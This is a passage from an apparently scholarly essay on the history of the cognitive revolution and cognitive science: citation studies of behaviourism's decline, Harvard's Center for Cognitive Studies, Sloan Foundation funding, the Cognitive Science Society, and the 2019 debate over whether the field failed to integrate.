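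Leahey also objected that hardly anyone noticed the revolution at the time. Baars called it a "quiet revolution" and wrote that experimental psychologists had not set out to make one. Leahey followed the historian I. Bernard Cohen, who counted an event as a scientific revolution only if people living through it saw it as one. This rule is stricter than Kuhn's, and readers who reject it can discount this objection. The length of the episode is harder to dismiss. Leahey quotes the historian Roy Porter's verdict that "long revolutions are terminological abuses", and even supporters of the cognitive revolution date it from 1948 to at least 1971.

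Outside the United States there was little behaviourism to overthrow. Miller told Baars that he had attacked the behaviourists at length in a 1963 talk at Oxford, which puzzled his audience. He later found out that England had three behaviourists and that none of them had been in the room. In *Origins of the cognitive (r)evolution*, Mandler (2002) argues that the Americans were largely returning to attitudes that predated behaviourism and had survived abroad. Mandler, a leading cognitive psychologist himself, called the change "slow and piecemeal". But he did think that behaviourism had failed, arguing that it could not handle the central questions of human psychology, partly because Watson had insisted that human and animal behaviour were continuous.

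Leahey's most provocative claim was that cognitive psychologists were still behaviourists of a sort. Nearly all of them agreed that organisms take in information, form representations, make decisions and act. Tolman and the theorists of covert responses could have agreed too, and several of those theorists became cognitive psychologists or taught people who did. Simon and a colleague wrote in 1980 that they wanted models explicit enough to produce a person's behaviour from the information in the stimulus, which is close to what Watson had wanted in 1913. Mandler told Baars that "everybody is a behaviorist today" in the sense that he had access only to other people's behaviour, not to their private experience.

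This shows that the two schools shared a method, but theory can change greatly while the method stays the same. Geologists study the Earth's core, even though they test their claims about it against readings taken at the surface.

### A story that gave psychologists an identity

Many psychologists remember a revolution, which needs explaining if none took place. Leahey's explanation was the influence of Kuhn's book. James Jenkins, who ran a centre for the study of human learning at the University of Minnesota in the 1960s, recalled that everybody there carried a copy. Graduate students learning dull techniques could see themselves as rebels against Hull, at a time when students elsewhere were rebelling over much broader issues. Kuhn withdrew some of his more radical proposals in the 1970 edition, but many psychologists did not notice.

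Engelen and colleagues cite critics who go further. William O'Donohue and his co-authors treat the "cognitive revolution" as rhetoric, and Sandy Hobbs and Mecca Chiesa call it an "origin myth" that cognitive psychologists invented to give themselves a shared identity. Spear argues in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?* that the story offers psychologists both unity and progress, and that a reputation as the winning school helps when a department divides up its resources.

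All this may be true, but a useful story can still be accurate. The sceptics also have their own interests. O'Donohue's article and Hobbs and Chiesa's both appeared in journals of behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology that Skinner founded. In 1994 one of its defenders, Kurt Salzinger, declared behaviour analysis "alive and kicking" while admitting that he had conducted no study of the question.

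### Counting citations

In *Changes in Modern Psychology*, Friman and colleagues (1993) tracked citations from 1979 to 1988 for four leading journals in each of three fields: cognitive psychology, behavioural psychology and psychoanalysis. Citations to the cognitive journals rose. The behavioural journals had high citation rates throughout, with no downward trend, and the psychoanalytic journals had lower rates but showed only marginal signs of decline. On these figures, no school had displaced another.

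The study's design makes that result less surprising than it looks. The data start in 1979, when any revolution should have been over. Friman and colleagues also counted citations from all sources, so behaviourists who cited one another could keep their journals' figures high after other psychologists had stopped reading them. Zagaria and Lombardi (2024), in *A new perspective on trends in psychology*, add that raw citation totals mean little without the number of papers each journal published.

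Robins, Gosling and Craik (1999), in *An empirical analysis of trends in psychology*, looked instead at what held general psychologists' attention. They searched four prestigious general journals from 1950 to 1997 for "conditioning" and for words beginning with "cognit" or "reinforc". They ran the same searches on dissertations and counted how often the general journals cited each school's leading journals. On all three measures, cognitive psychology rose and behavioural psychology fell. Cognitive terms appeared in about 3% of the general journals' articles in the early 1950s and nearly 18% by the mid-1990s. *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (1998), the same team's earlier summary in American Scientist, dated the point at which cognitive psychology overtook behavioural psychology to about 1971 by subject matter and about 1979 by citations. An apparent revival of behaviourism in 1992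 turned out to consist of tributes to Skinner after his death.

Keywords are a better guide to vocabulary than to theory. A therapist can write about "cognitive" behavioural therapy without necessarily believing anything about computation. Nor does overtaking behaviourism show that cognitive psychology dominated the field. Spear reanalysed the citation data and found that in 1995, the cognitive journals' best year, they received only 344 of the 16,727 citations in the four general journals, or about 2%. A single social psychology journal received more.

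Neither team could say much about how strong behaviourism had been. Braat and colleagues studied this using 119,278 psychology papers from 1920 to 1970, without deciding in advance who was a behaviourist. Their software mapped authors by how often papers cited them together, then grouped them into clusters. Among the 200 or so most-cited authors of each decade, the cluster containing the recognised behaviourists received 19% of the citations in the 1920s, 30% in the 1930s, and 27% or 28% in each of the next three decades. The largest cluster always consisted of researchers who measured intelligence, abilities and personality.

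So behaviourists never made up most of American psychology. They may still have been the strongest group within *experimental* psychology, because the mental testers and the psychoanalysts were mostly doing something else. The participants' story depends on this narrower claim. Citations also don't show what professors taught or which words an editor would accept, and Miller's complaint about the 1940s concerned that kind of power. When Braat and colleagues mapped the words in titles instead, the share of typically behaviourist terms kept growing until at least the 1950s. Some opponents of behaviourism also ended up in the behaviourist citation cluster, because authors often cite critics alongside the people they criticise.

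Engelen and colleagues extended the method to 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990, a period covering the rise of cognitive psychology and the decline of behaviourism. The table gives each school's share of citations on their maps of the 800 most-cited authors.

| Period | Behaviourist cluster | Cognitive cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14% | none |
| 1951–55 | 31% | none |
| 1956–60 | 26% | none |
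| 1961–65 | 22% | 18% |
| 1966–70 | 20% | 18% |
| 1971–75 | 21% | 26% |
| 1976–80 | 21% | 26% |
| 1981–85 | 8% | 25% |
| 1986–90 | 5% | 28% |

The exact figures depend on how many authors the map includes. For 1956–60, the behaviourist share ranges from 15% on the largest usable map to 37% on the smallest. The order of events varies much less. Cognitive psychologists established themselves within about ten years, and for most of that time the psychoanalysts and mental testers lost ground while the behaviourists lost very little. The behaviourists declined mainly from the late 1970s onwards.

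The same data suggest why Friman and colleagues saw no decline. A school can look healthy in its own journals for years after other psychologists have lost interest in it, and by the late 1970s the behaviourists were relying more on specialist journals of their own. The general *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, their second most-cited journal in the early 1960s, had dropped out of their top five.

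Engelen and colleagues also used citation records to check Gardner's remark about gifted students. In the early 1960s the 25 most-cited cognitive psychologists had a median age of 47, almost the same as the leading behaviourists. By the late 1960s the median was about 43 for the cognitive psychologists and 51 for the behaviourists. Younger researchers did come to prefer cognitive psychology, but only after a period when both schools attracted them. The most-cited researchers are rarely students, so this is indirect evidence at best.

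### Topic, theory and displacement

The term "cognitive revolution" covers at least three claims, and some could be true while others are false: that American psychologists changed their topic, that they changed their theories, and that one school displaced another.

Psychology's topics changed modestly. "Short term memory", "recall" and "information" joined the hundred most common terms in psychologists' titles during the 1960s. But experimenters had studied perception and attention throughout the behaviourist decades, though learning overshadowed both, and had studied memory under other names. Psychologists still mostly ignored conscious experience, which had been their main subject before Watson. Leahey points out that cognitive psychologists of the 1970s could be as dismissive of introspection as any behaviourist.

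The theories changed much more. A survey of the dispute in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, summarises John Greenwood's view that the break lay in what psychologists allowed into an explanation. Many behaviourists defined an inner variable entirely by the operations that measured it. Hunger, for instance, might mean only so many hours without food. A cognitive psychologist who posits a short-term memory store means something that exists in the person and has further properties to discover, such as its capacity and how fast its contents fade. Tolman had already talked about inner states in this way, but unlike programmers, he couldn't specify a mechanism. Even a behaviourist, John Staddon, grants that the computer overcame his colleagues' old objection that theories of the mind were inexact. He also blames Skinner's hostility to formal theory for leaving behaviourists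 with little to offer in return.

This was a deep change, but psychologists on either side could still follow each other's arguments. William Estes, who had written with Skinner, did behaviourist work early in his career and cognitive work later. Engelen and colleagues' software puts him in different clusters depending on the size of the map. He could hardly have moved from one school to the other so gradually if they had shared no standards.

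Cognitive psychologists did displace the behaviourists, but later than the usual story says and not throughout psychology. By the late 1980s the behaviourists had almost vanished from the most-cited authors, but clinical psychologists kept reading them. When Spear examined a leading clinical journal's citation links for 2004, he found two behavioural journals among the top 25 and no cognitive ones. Cognitive psychologists also did not come to dominate the discipline as the behaviourists supposedly had. Zagaria and Lombardi, who followed the main schools up to 2020, still found no paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and cognitive psychologists received no more than a third of the citations on any of the maps that Engelen and colleagues drew.

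## The centres, journals, societies and departments that made it a field

Cognitive psychologists could work in psychology departments while they were displacing the behaviourists, but researchers who wanted to combine psychology with linguistics or computing had no department of their own. From 1960 onwards they gained a centre at Harvard, then funding from a foundation, journals and a society, and at a few universities a department.

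### Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies

In 1945 the psychologist Jerome Bruner tried to get an appointment in Harvard's sociology department. Harvard's leading psychologists and the sociologist Talcott Parsons supported him. According to Cohen-Cole (2007), in *Instituting the science of mind*, two other sociologists blocked the appointment because they thought his interests and methods lay too far outside their field.

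By the late 1950s Bruner was running a research group called the Cognition Project. George Miller, who was unhappy with both Skinner's behaviourism and the Harvard laboratory that measured sensations, joined him. In 1960 they turned the project into the Center for Cognitive Studies. A dean found them space, and Bruner obtained a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. *What was/is "Cognitive Science" (CS)?* (Ash, 2024) describes the grant as generous and unrestricted. Miller told Cohen-Cole that the war had forced both men to work across disciplines, and that they had enjoyed it and wanted to do it again.

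Their guests came from many fields. They included the psychologists Ulric Neisser, Daniel Kahneman and Bärbel Inhelder, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Roman Jakobson, the mathematicians Benoit Mandelbrot and Seymour Papert, Herbert Simon, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, a paediatrician and a historian. Miller recalled that Chomsky, the philosopher Nelson Goodman and the psychologist Peter Wason influenced him most. Two other members, Donald Norman and Willem Levelt, remembered constant seminars and visitors, and no duties.

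Cohen-Cole finds two successive research cultures at the Center. In the early years its members exchanged ideas and methods, which suited directors and patrons who believed that creative scientists search widely for new tools. A few years later, with their projects well under way, members worked in parallel even though they still shared a building, evidently because each now had a method that worked. In Cohen-Cole's terms, the Center had gone from interdisciplinary to multidisciplinary.

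Computers played a surprisingly small part at the Center. Ash cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that its staff could never get their mainframe to work properly, but adds that someone with personal knowledge of the machine says it worked well enough.

The Center closed in 1972, the year Bruner moved to Oxford. Miller had left for Rockefeller University in the late 1960s, and no department at Harvard took over their work. The Center's influence spread through the people who had been there. Levelt helped to found a Max Planck institute in Nijmegen, and Norman modelled the programme at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) on what he had seen at Harvard. Dan Slobin, who joined the Center as Bruner's student in 1960, told the Association for Psychological Science that Bruner had got him his job at Berkeley. The Center could give young researchers ideas and a patron, but they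 needed other institutions to hire them if they were to have careers.

### How the Sloan Foundation came to fund six disciplines

In the 1960s people at Harvard spoke of "cognitive studies", people at Carnegie-Mellon of "information-processing psychology" and people at La Jolla, where UCSD is, of "cognitive science". Miller thought the choice of name hardly mattered until 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation became interested. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind next, and picked "cognitive science" as the name.

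Miller heard about the plan in 1977. As he remembered it, a member of the foundation's staff had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending artificial intelligence. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers and that AI was only part of a much larger movement. His timing was good, because the foundation was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment. He told the foundation that at least six disciplines were involved, although he considered only psychology, linguistics and computer science central.

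The list of six disciplines that textbooks still print therefore partly reflects a lobbyist's need for a broad constituency. This is a reason not to treat the list as evidence of which disciplines were already working together, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

The Kansas City committee of 1978 drew the six disciplines as a hexagon, with lines for the areas of research that connected them. Computational linguistics joined computer science to linguistics, cybernetics joined computer science to neuroscience, and studies of how the brain evolved joined neuroscience to anthropology. Each line connected two disciplines, so the diagram could not show work that needed three or more.

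According to the report, "a common research objective" held the hexagon together. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, quotes its definition of that objective, which was "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain realises them. An objective is less than a theory, since people can share one and still have incompatible ideas about how to reach it. But this one assumed that the mind represents and computes, so anyone who doubted that was outside the field by definition.

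Howard Gardner wrote in his history of the field that most readers were hostile to the report. In his view, each of them read it from the perspective of a single discipline and found their own work slighted, and cognitive scientists had no agreed assumptions or methods that its writers could appeal to. The foundation nevertheless sent the report to another committee of experts and then accepted it.

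Sloan gave grants to several universities, including UCSD, on condition that they used the money to promote communication between disciplines. It gave a smaller grant to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. Sloan also helped to pay for the early years of a journal, as The Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1979) acknowledged. It helped to fund three conferences on teaching cognitive science, at the University of Rochester, Vassar College and Hampshire College.

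Miller judged that the programme made many scholars familiar with, and tolerant of, other disciplines, and that seminars and symposia flourished for several years. The foundation then turned to other things. A grant for communication pays for seminars, but it does not fund long-term jobs for the people who learn from them.

### The journals and the Society

Jacques Mehler, a psychologist who had worked at the Center, founded the journal *Cognition* in 1972. It published philosophy, linguistics and neuroscience alongside psychology, but little computer science. The phrase "cognitive science" caught on after two books used it in 1975. In one, Norman's group at UCSD suggested that people from linguistics, AI and psychology might be creating a new field. The other came from the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow and the psychologist Allan Collins.

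Collins and Norman then started the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 with two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak. Gentner describes Collins and Norman, both psychologists, as leaning strongly towards AI themselves. In 1979 Collins, Norman and Schank incorporated the Cognitive Science Society, which held its first meeting at La Jolla that year with help from UCSD's Sloan grant. The society took over the journal in 1980. Sloan was still paying part of the cost of the society's third conference, held at Berkeley (Cognitive Science Society, 1981).

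Ash considers the journal a better marker of the new discipline than the Harvard Center, because the people who created cognitive science did not at first try to found a discipline and stayed in their original ones. A journal and a society do last longer than a visiting fellowship, but this journal's founders came from two of the six disciplines in the hexagon, and its subtitle was correspondingly narrow. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, traced how the editors changed it.

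| Years | Fields named in the subtitle of *Cognitive Science* |
|---|---|
| 1977–84 | Artificial intelligence, psychology, language |
| 1985–87 | None (the subtitle only recorded a merger with the journal *Cognition and Brain Theory*) |
| 1988–96 | Artificial intelligence, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy, psychology |
| From 1997 | Anthropology, artificial intelligence, education, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy, psychology |

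The journal's original subtitle included the topic "language", but linguistics was not named on the cover as a discipline until 1988. Philosophy and neuroscience were added the same year, although the journal had merged in 1985 with one that was stronger in both fields. Collins had announced in a 1980 editorial that the journal now covered all three disciplines and cognitive anthropology, but anthropology was not added to the cover until 1997. From 1988 the disciplines were listed alphabetically. Schunn, Crowley and Okada, in *Cognitive Science*, a later study with the same name as the journal, take this as a sign that the editors wanted equal contributions from each discipline.

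Schunn and colleagues examined journal issues up to 2002 and found no first author from an anthropology department.

The editors had the practical advantage of room for long papers, because the journal published only three to five an issue for most of its history. An author who combines an experiment with a computer model needs the extra pages to explain each half to readers who know only the other.

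### Departments, programmes and who makes the decisions

Organised teaching in cognitive science began in about 1970 at institutions including the University of Chicago and Hampshire College. By 1993 more than forty American universities and colleges offered it to undergraduates, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings 1993), the report of a workshop for the National Science Foundation. Only a few, including Brown, MIT and UCSD, had a department, while most had a programme staffed by other departments. Some programmes were close to being departments, and others were little more than catalogue entries that a few designated teachers looked after.

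Schunn and colleagues counted at least 47 departments and institutes of cognitive science worldwide by 1996. They searched authors' affiliations in a psychology database and an education database, so they could easily have missed places whose staff published mostly in computer science or philosophy. By then, researchers at such departments and institutes made up almost a fifth of the journal's recent first authors.

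A department and a programme may offer students much the same lectures, but they differ in who decides which people get jobs, keep them and train successors. Over a few decades, those decisions determine whether a field produces its own researchers or borrows them from other fields.

UCSD has a cognitive science department, which Norman helped to start, so it can advertise for a cognitive scientist and judge the applicants by its own standards. Princeton has a programme, which Miller later helped to set up, and it relies on teachers who hold their posts in departments such as psychology, philosophy and computer science. To hire somebody who works on both language and computation, the programme needs one of those departments to want that person too. Stillings reports that programmes generally struggle to get new appointments and often have to renegotiate their budgets and their teachers' time.

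Promotion gives home departments even more influence. A philosopher in UCSD's cognitive science department who runs experiments is judged for tenure by other cognitive scientists, whereas one who teaches in a programme has to satisfy philosophers, who may not count the experiments as philosophy. The workshop heard that people who try to start programmes may fear for their own tenure. Their departments also worry that a new programme could compete with them for students, money and rooms.

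A department can do most for integration through doctoral training. A psychology graduate student in a cognitive science programme still has to write a thesis that psychologists will pass, and will probably apply for jobs in psychology. UC San Diego's cognitive science department awards its own doctorates, and its students can choose topics that would be awkward elsewhere. The theses listed in UC San Diego's *Graduate Alumni* include studies of distributed cognition in olive baboons, how songbirds and humans use pitch to recognise vocalisations, and how people explore museums.

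Having a department doesn't guarantee integration, though. A new department has to recruit people with doctorates in existing disciplines. Schunn and colleagues surveyed authors at the Society's conferences in the mid-1990s and found that 68% of those working in cognitive science departments had trained as psychologists and 21% as computer scientists. Older departments can also hire from other disciplines. About a fifth of the authors working in them had trained in a different discipline, most often computer scientists in psychology departments, followed by psychologists in computer science departments. A programme whose members stay in touch with colleagues like these may do as much for integration as a separate department that has little contact with other departments.

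Journals and conferences, rather than departments or programmes, largely control peer review. The Society's conference has used it since 1983, and by the early 2000s was accepting about 40% of submitted papers. Gentner points out that reviewers recognise excellent work more easily in their own area, so a discipline that supplies most of the reviewers tends to keep supplying most of the papers. She complains that the Society's reviewers kept asking for experiments on human subjects, even when a paper presented a sound computer simulation or an analysis of a large body of text. Her remedies include putting members of every constituent discipline on the review boards. Peer review also affects hiring, because appointment committees look at what candidates have published.

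The Society still holds its conference, which met in San Francisco in 2025 and is planned for Rio de Janeiro in 2026. It also publishes a second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. The original journal's subtitle, which used to list disciplines, is now "A Multidisciplinary Journal". UCSD still has a department that trains its own doctoral students, but Brown merged its department with psychology in 2010.

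## The case that cognitive science failed to integrate

Rafael Núñez works in UCSD's cognitive science department, so he had more reason than most to want the field to have succeeded. Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, nevertheless concluded that it had failed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive science was meant to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories.
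2. A mature field of that kind would show it in its papers, its staff and its teaching.
3. Cognitive science doesn't show it in any of these.
4. So the programme failed.

The first premise is a historical claim that some of the founders deny. The second is based on how disciplines usually mature, with most of their professors eventually holding doctorates in the subject itself, as in mathematics or linguistics. According to Núñez and colleagues, the field's early planners expected cognitive science departments to outgrow the six founding disciplines in this way.

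### Lakatos's standard

The argument's idea of success comes from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who wanted to explain how scientists can reasonably keep a theory that seems to conflict with the evidence. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of basic claims that its members agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune near its calculated position.

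In Lakatos's terms, a programme is progressive if changes like this one predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only patch the belt to fit known facts. Astronomers also attributed an oddity in Mercury's orbit to an unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist. A programme that repeatedly needed explanations that failed in this way would be degenerating.

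The hard core of cognitive science would be the claim that cognition is computation. Núñez and colleagues argued that several schools within the field had challenged and partly refuted this core, and that nobody had built a robust protective belt around it. They concluded that the programme had degenerated.

The claim that cognitive science is a degenerating programme is the weakest part of their case. Testing it requires looking at what the programme's theories predicted and whether the predictions came true, but the team counted authors, citations, doctorates and courses instead. The balance of disciplines in a field doesn't determine whether its predictions succeed, and a programme run entirely by psychologists could make one successful prediction after another. *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science* (Cooper, 2019) separates the charge that the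 field never became coherent from the charge that it failed as a Lakatosian programme, and the team's counts bear only on the first.

Núñez and colleagues' explanation of psychology's dominance also makes the second charge harder to sustain. They think that researchers in the other disciplines gradually lost interest in studying the mind as a computer, which left cognitive psychology over-represented because it fitted the original core best. They cite the announcement of the Cognitive Science Society's 2017 conference, which proposed computation as a "foundational theory". But if the researchers who stayed still accept that core, the programme has lost members and kept its central claim. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, see less agreement, pointing out that the Society describes its common goal as understanding the human mind and doesn't mention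 computation.

### Four indicators

Two of the indicators concern publications and two concern training. *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier studies had looked mostly at publications, which reveal little about a field's future researchers.

| Indicator | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' departments | 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | More than half of the affiliations were in psychology |
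| Citation links between journals | Journals that cited *Cognitive Science*, or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Psychology journals dominated in all three years |
| Doctoral fields of staff | The four departments that award doctorates in cognitive science | Psychology was over-represented |
| Degree requirements | All 33 North American institutions offering a bachelor's degree in cognitive science in 2018 | No course was compulsory at all of them |

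The other disciplines had small shares of the affiliations. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, quotes 8.5% for computer science, 7% for neuroscience, 3% for philosophy and 1% for anthropology. Fewer than 10% came from departments or programmes in cognitive science itself. The citation data support the same conclusion. The number of journals linked to *Cognitive Science* fell by 23% over the period. Computer science journals dropped out, and anthropology and philosophy journals were absent in all three years.

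The four departments differed a good deal. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, notes that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leaned towards psychology, Johns Hopkins towards linguistics and the Central European University towards neuroscience. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, says that none of the four had a staff member trained in anthropology.

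For the undergraduate degrees, the team counted a course as cognitive science if its code or title labelled it that way. Only 8 of the 33 institutions took more than half of their required coursework from such courses. Eighteen took a quarter or less, including seven that required none. No discipline, including psychology, was a core requirement at more than 80% of the institutions, and no institution had anthropology as a core requirement.

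Goldrick (2025), in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, gives the example of a programme without a department. Its major requires 14 courses, but only two of the compulsory ones are specifically for cognitive science students, and the programme has the equivalent of half a full-time teacher of its own.

Counting course names is a crude measure. Goldrick also describes an introductory course at Franklin & Marshall College that examines morality through philosophy, psychology, anthropology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. A count of compulsory anthropology courses would miss the anthropology taught there. Still, better counting could hardly remove all the variation between the 33 degrees. An employer can assume that a physics graduate has studied mechanics, but can make no equivalent assumption about a cognitive science graduate.

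### What a department reveals about a paper

An author's department is a rough guide to what the author works on. Bender has a background in anthropology but works in a department of psychosocial science, and says that anthropologists who study cognition often end up outside anthropology departments.

Counting authors' disciplines can also overstate a field's contribution. Coltheart discusses a 1968 paper on what makes sentences complex, written by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Garrett, and the linguist Bever. They took their theory from Chomsky's linguistics and tested it with psychological experiments, in which people paraphrased sentences or rebuilt them from scrambled words. The paper used no philosophy, but such a count would credit philosophy with a third of it.

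Coltheart instead read all 131 papers in the 2021 volume of *Cognitive Science* and judged that 77 of them (59%) drew on at least two disciplines. Philosophy contributed to 18 papers (14%) and anthropology to 6 (5%), well above their shares of the affiliations. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the affiliation shares, because one paper can draw on several disciplines. Coltheart also made all the judgements himself, and he was arguing that psychology belongs at the centre of the field. Still, his reading suggests that psychologists draw on other disciplines more than one would expect from their affiliations. The imbalance remains, though, since he found that all 131 papers used cognitive psychology.

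### Trees, base rates and a single journal

Núñez and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to work out which journals belong together. The usual procedure starts with each journal as its own group, merges the two most similar groups, and repeats this until one group is left. The mergers form a tree. Schunn, who led the earlier studies of the Society and its journal, objects that the method produces a tree whether or not the data have that shape. A journal that connects several disciplines ought to sit between them, but a tree puts it on a single branch.

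Suppose a cognitive science journal has a similarity of 0.50 with a psychology journal and 0.48 with a linguistics journal, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the psychology and linguistics journals have a similarity of only 0.10 with each other. The procedure merges the cognitive science and psychology journals first. If it then averages their similarities to the linguistics journal, it gets (0.48 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.29. On the finished tree, the cognitive science journal looks close to psychology and far from linguistics, although it is almost equally similar to both.

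Schunn also noticed that in the published trees the core journals, including *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition*, formed an increasingly strong cluster from 2000 to 2014 and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. This fits badly with the idea that psychology absorbed cognitive science. He wants somebody to repeat the analysis with methods that can also find rings and networks. Those methods might well change how the journals group, but they would not bring in any anthropology or philosophy journals, because those were already missing before the trees were drawn.

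Psychology is also a much bigger discipline than most of the others. Bender compares the American Psychological Association, with over 118,000 members, to the American Anthropological Association, with 10,000. If members of both were equally likely to write for the journal, and psychologists supplied half of the affiliations, anthropologists would supply about 4%, but they supplied 1%. Neither membership list is a good measure of potential authors, since many psychologists are therapists and few anthropologists study cognition. But the journal would be lopsided even if everyone who studied the mind collaborated perfectly.

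Psychology's size also affects the other indicators. People trained in psychology know its literature best and are likely to cite it most, so a citation analysis will tend to place a journal with many such authors beside psychology journals. The authors' departments, the citation links and the staff's doctorates therefore partly measure the same thing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

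Both publication indicators came from a single journal, *Cognitive Science*. Bender also looked at the Society's other journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which mainly publishes themed collections of articles. Of 442 contributions to these collections between 2009 and 2018, 55 (about 12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. However, the journal's editors sought out neglected work, and one collection was about anthropology's role in the field. *Cognitive Science* mostly depends on what researchers choose to submit, so it is a better guide to what they do without prompting. The imbalance also extends beyond that journal. In *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, Abburu and Mukherjee (2024) found that 57% of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* from 2012 to 2022 were from psychology departments, as were 50% in the Society's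 conference proceedings.

Bender's point about books is harder to answer. Anthropologists publish much of their work in monographs and edited volumes, which an analysis of journals leaves out. In 2008 *Cognitive Science* published an article by Astuti and Harris on how people in rural Madagascar understand death and the life of the ancestors. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals. Even if the journal published many more articles like this one, anthropology would still barely appear in its citation data.

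### What a mature field looks like

Schunn also disagrees with the second premise, and better counting would not settle that disagreement. He thinks Lakatos and other philosophers of that period took physics as their model, and that physics is unusual. Introductory courses in physics and chemistry mostly teach material that is over a century old and no longer disputed. Psychologists have studied forgetting since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1880 and still can't agree whether its main cause is decay or interference from other memories. Psychology may not count as a mature field if maturity requires a settled core.

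Núñez and colleagues count psychology and philosophy as mature because professors in these fields normally hold doctorates in them. But philosophers have long had their own doctorates and departments, and they still agree on few theories. A field can therefore have the institutions of a mature discipline without integrated theories, so its institutions are poor evidence about its theories.

Schunn regards the differences between departments as sensible specialisation, because no department can cover six disciplines well. A department strong in linguistics can compete for students with one strong in neuroscience, and a cut in neuroscience funding won't damage both equally. Rosenbloom and Forbus are not surprised that there are so few departments, because most interdisciplinary programmes aren't departments and making every student an expert in everything would take far too long. They describe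 the usual approach as training students to a high standard in one discipline's methods, with a working knowledge of the others. They also think that the mixture of terms in cognitive science papers is turning from a pidgin, a rough blend of several languages, into a creole, which a new generation speaks natively. This is more a hope than a finding, because their evidence is their own observation of graduate students and young researchers.

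These are good reasons for departments to hire different people, but they don't explain why seven institutions award a degree in cognitive science without requiring any course in the field.

### The reply of 2020

The article drew eleven commentaries, and Núñez and colleagues answered them in 2020. They based their reply on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work, which corresponds to Howard Gardner's weak and strong versions of cognitive science. In a passage that Coltheart quotes, they argue that the field has the collaborations of the weak version but has failed to become the cohesive science of the strong one.

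This reply addresses several of the critics at once. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, called the field thriving in both research and education. French (2019), in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, called it alive and well, though not on the path its founders anticipated. Someone who thinks the field failed to integrate can accept both descriptions, since a great deal of good collaboration need not produce a single science. But the reply also depends more on the first premise, because if the founders only ever wanted the weak version, they got it.

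The distinction also complicates the publication data, because a field can have an even mix of disciplines without being integrated. Six equal groups of researchers who never read one another's work would produce a balanced table of affiliations. Psychologists who had thoroughly absorbed linguistics and computing would still be counted as psychologists, so their table would look lopsided. Bender adds that integration can become hard to detect. Once an idea from anthropology is widely accepted, such as the view that thinking can be distributed across people and their tools, later researchers forget where it came from and stop citing anthropologists for it.

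Hardly anyone disputes the imbalance. Schunn sees no point in debating it, and Bender largely accepts the data. In *Becoming cognitive science*, Goldstone (2019) defends the field's diversity while acknowledging its "looming absorption" into psychology. In *What future for cognitive science(s)?*, Dellantonio and Pastore write that the cognitive sciences have not unified after almost seventy years.

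The third premise therefore holds for the field's staff and teaching and, with some allowance for base rates, for its papers. The second holds only in part. A discipline that wants to train its own successors needs doctoral departments and some agreement about what to teach, and cognitive science has few such departments and little such agreement. But balanced authorship and a standard curriculum are not reliable signs of integrated theories. The evidence is enough to conclude that cognitive science has not become a self-sustaining discipline, but concluding that its research programme degenerated would require examining the theories themselves.

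## The case that cognitive science was meant to be plural

In August 2019 the psychologist Dedre Gentner sent *What happened to cognitive science?* to two founders of the Cognitive Science Society, Donald Norman and Allan Collins. She asked them whether they had meant the new science to have a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories, as the paper's first premise states.

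Gentner printed both replies. Norman wrote that he had "most definitely" not expected a single coherent view of cognition, or even a single definition of the word. He thought no discipline had such a view, and his examples included physics and chemistry. Cognitive science has to cover the neurological basis of cognition and the role of metaphor in thought, and he couldn't imagine one theory that united them.

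Coltheart reports that both Norman and Collins said no, but Collins actually said that he had not thought about the question, and he doubted that Norman or their co-founder Roger Schank had. They had noticed that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were dealing with related issues, and they wanted a journal for "the theoretical interactions between them". Collins's answer helps the pluralists, who think a field can thrive with several theories and methods without unifying them, less than Norman's does, because if the founders never considered integration, they didn't plan for plurality either. But it is still awkward for Núñez and colleagues, who wrote about what the field "was meant to" have.

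Both men were looking back forty years and had just received an article that called their field a failure, so they may have remembered its original aims as more modest than they were.

### What the founders wrote at the time

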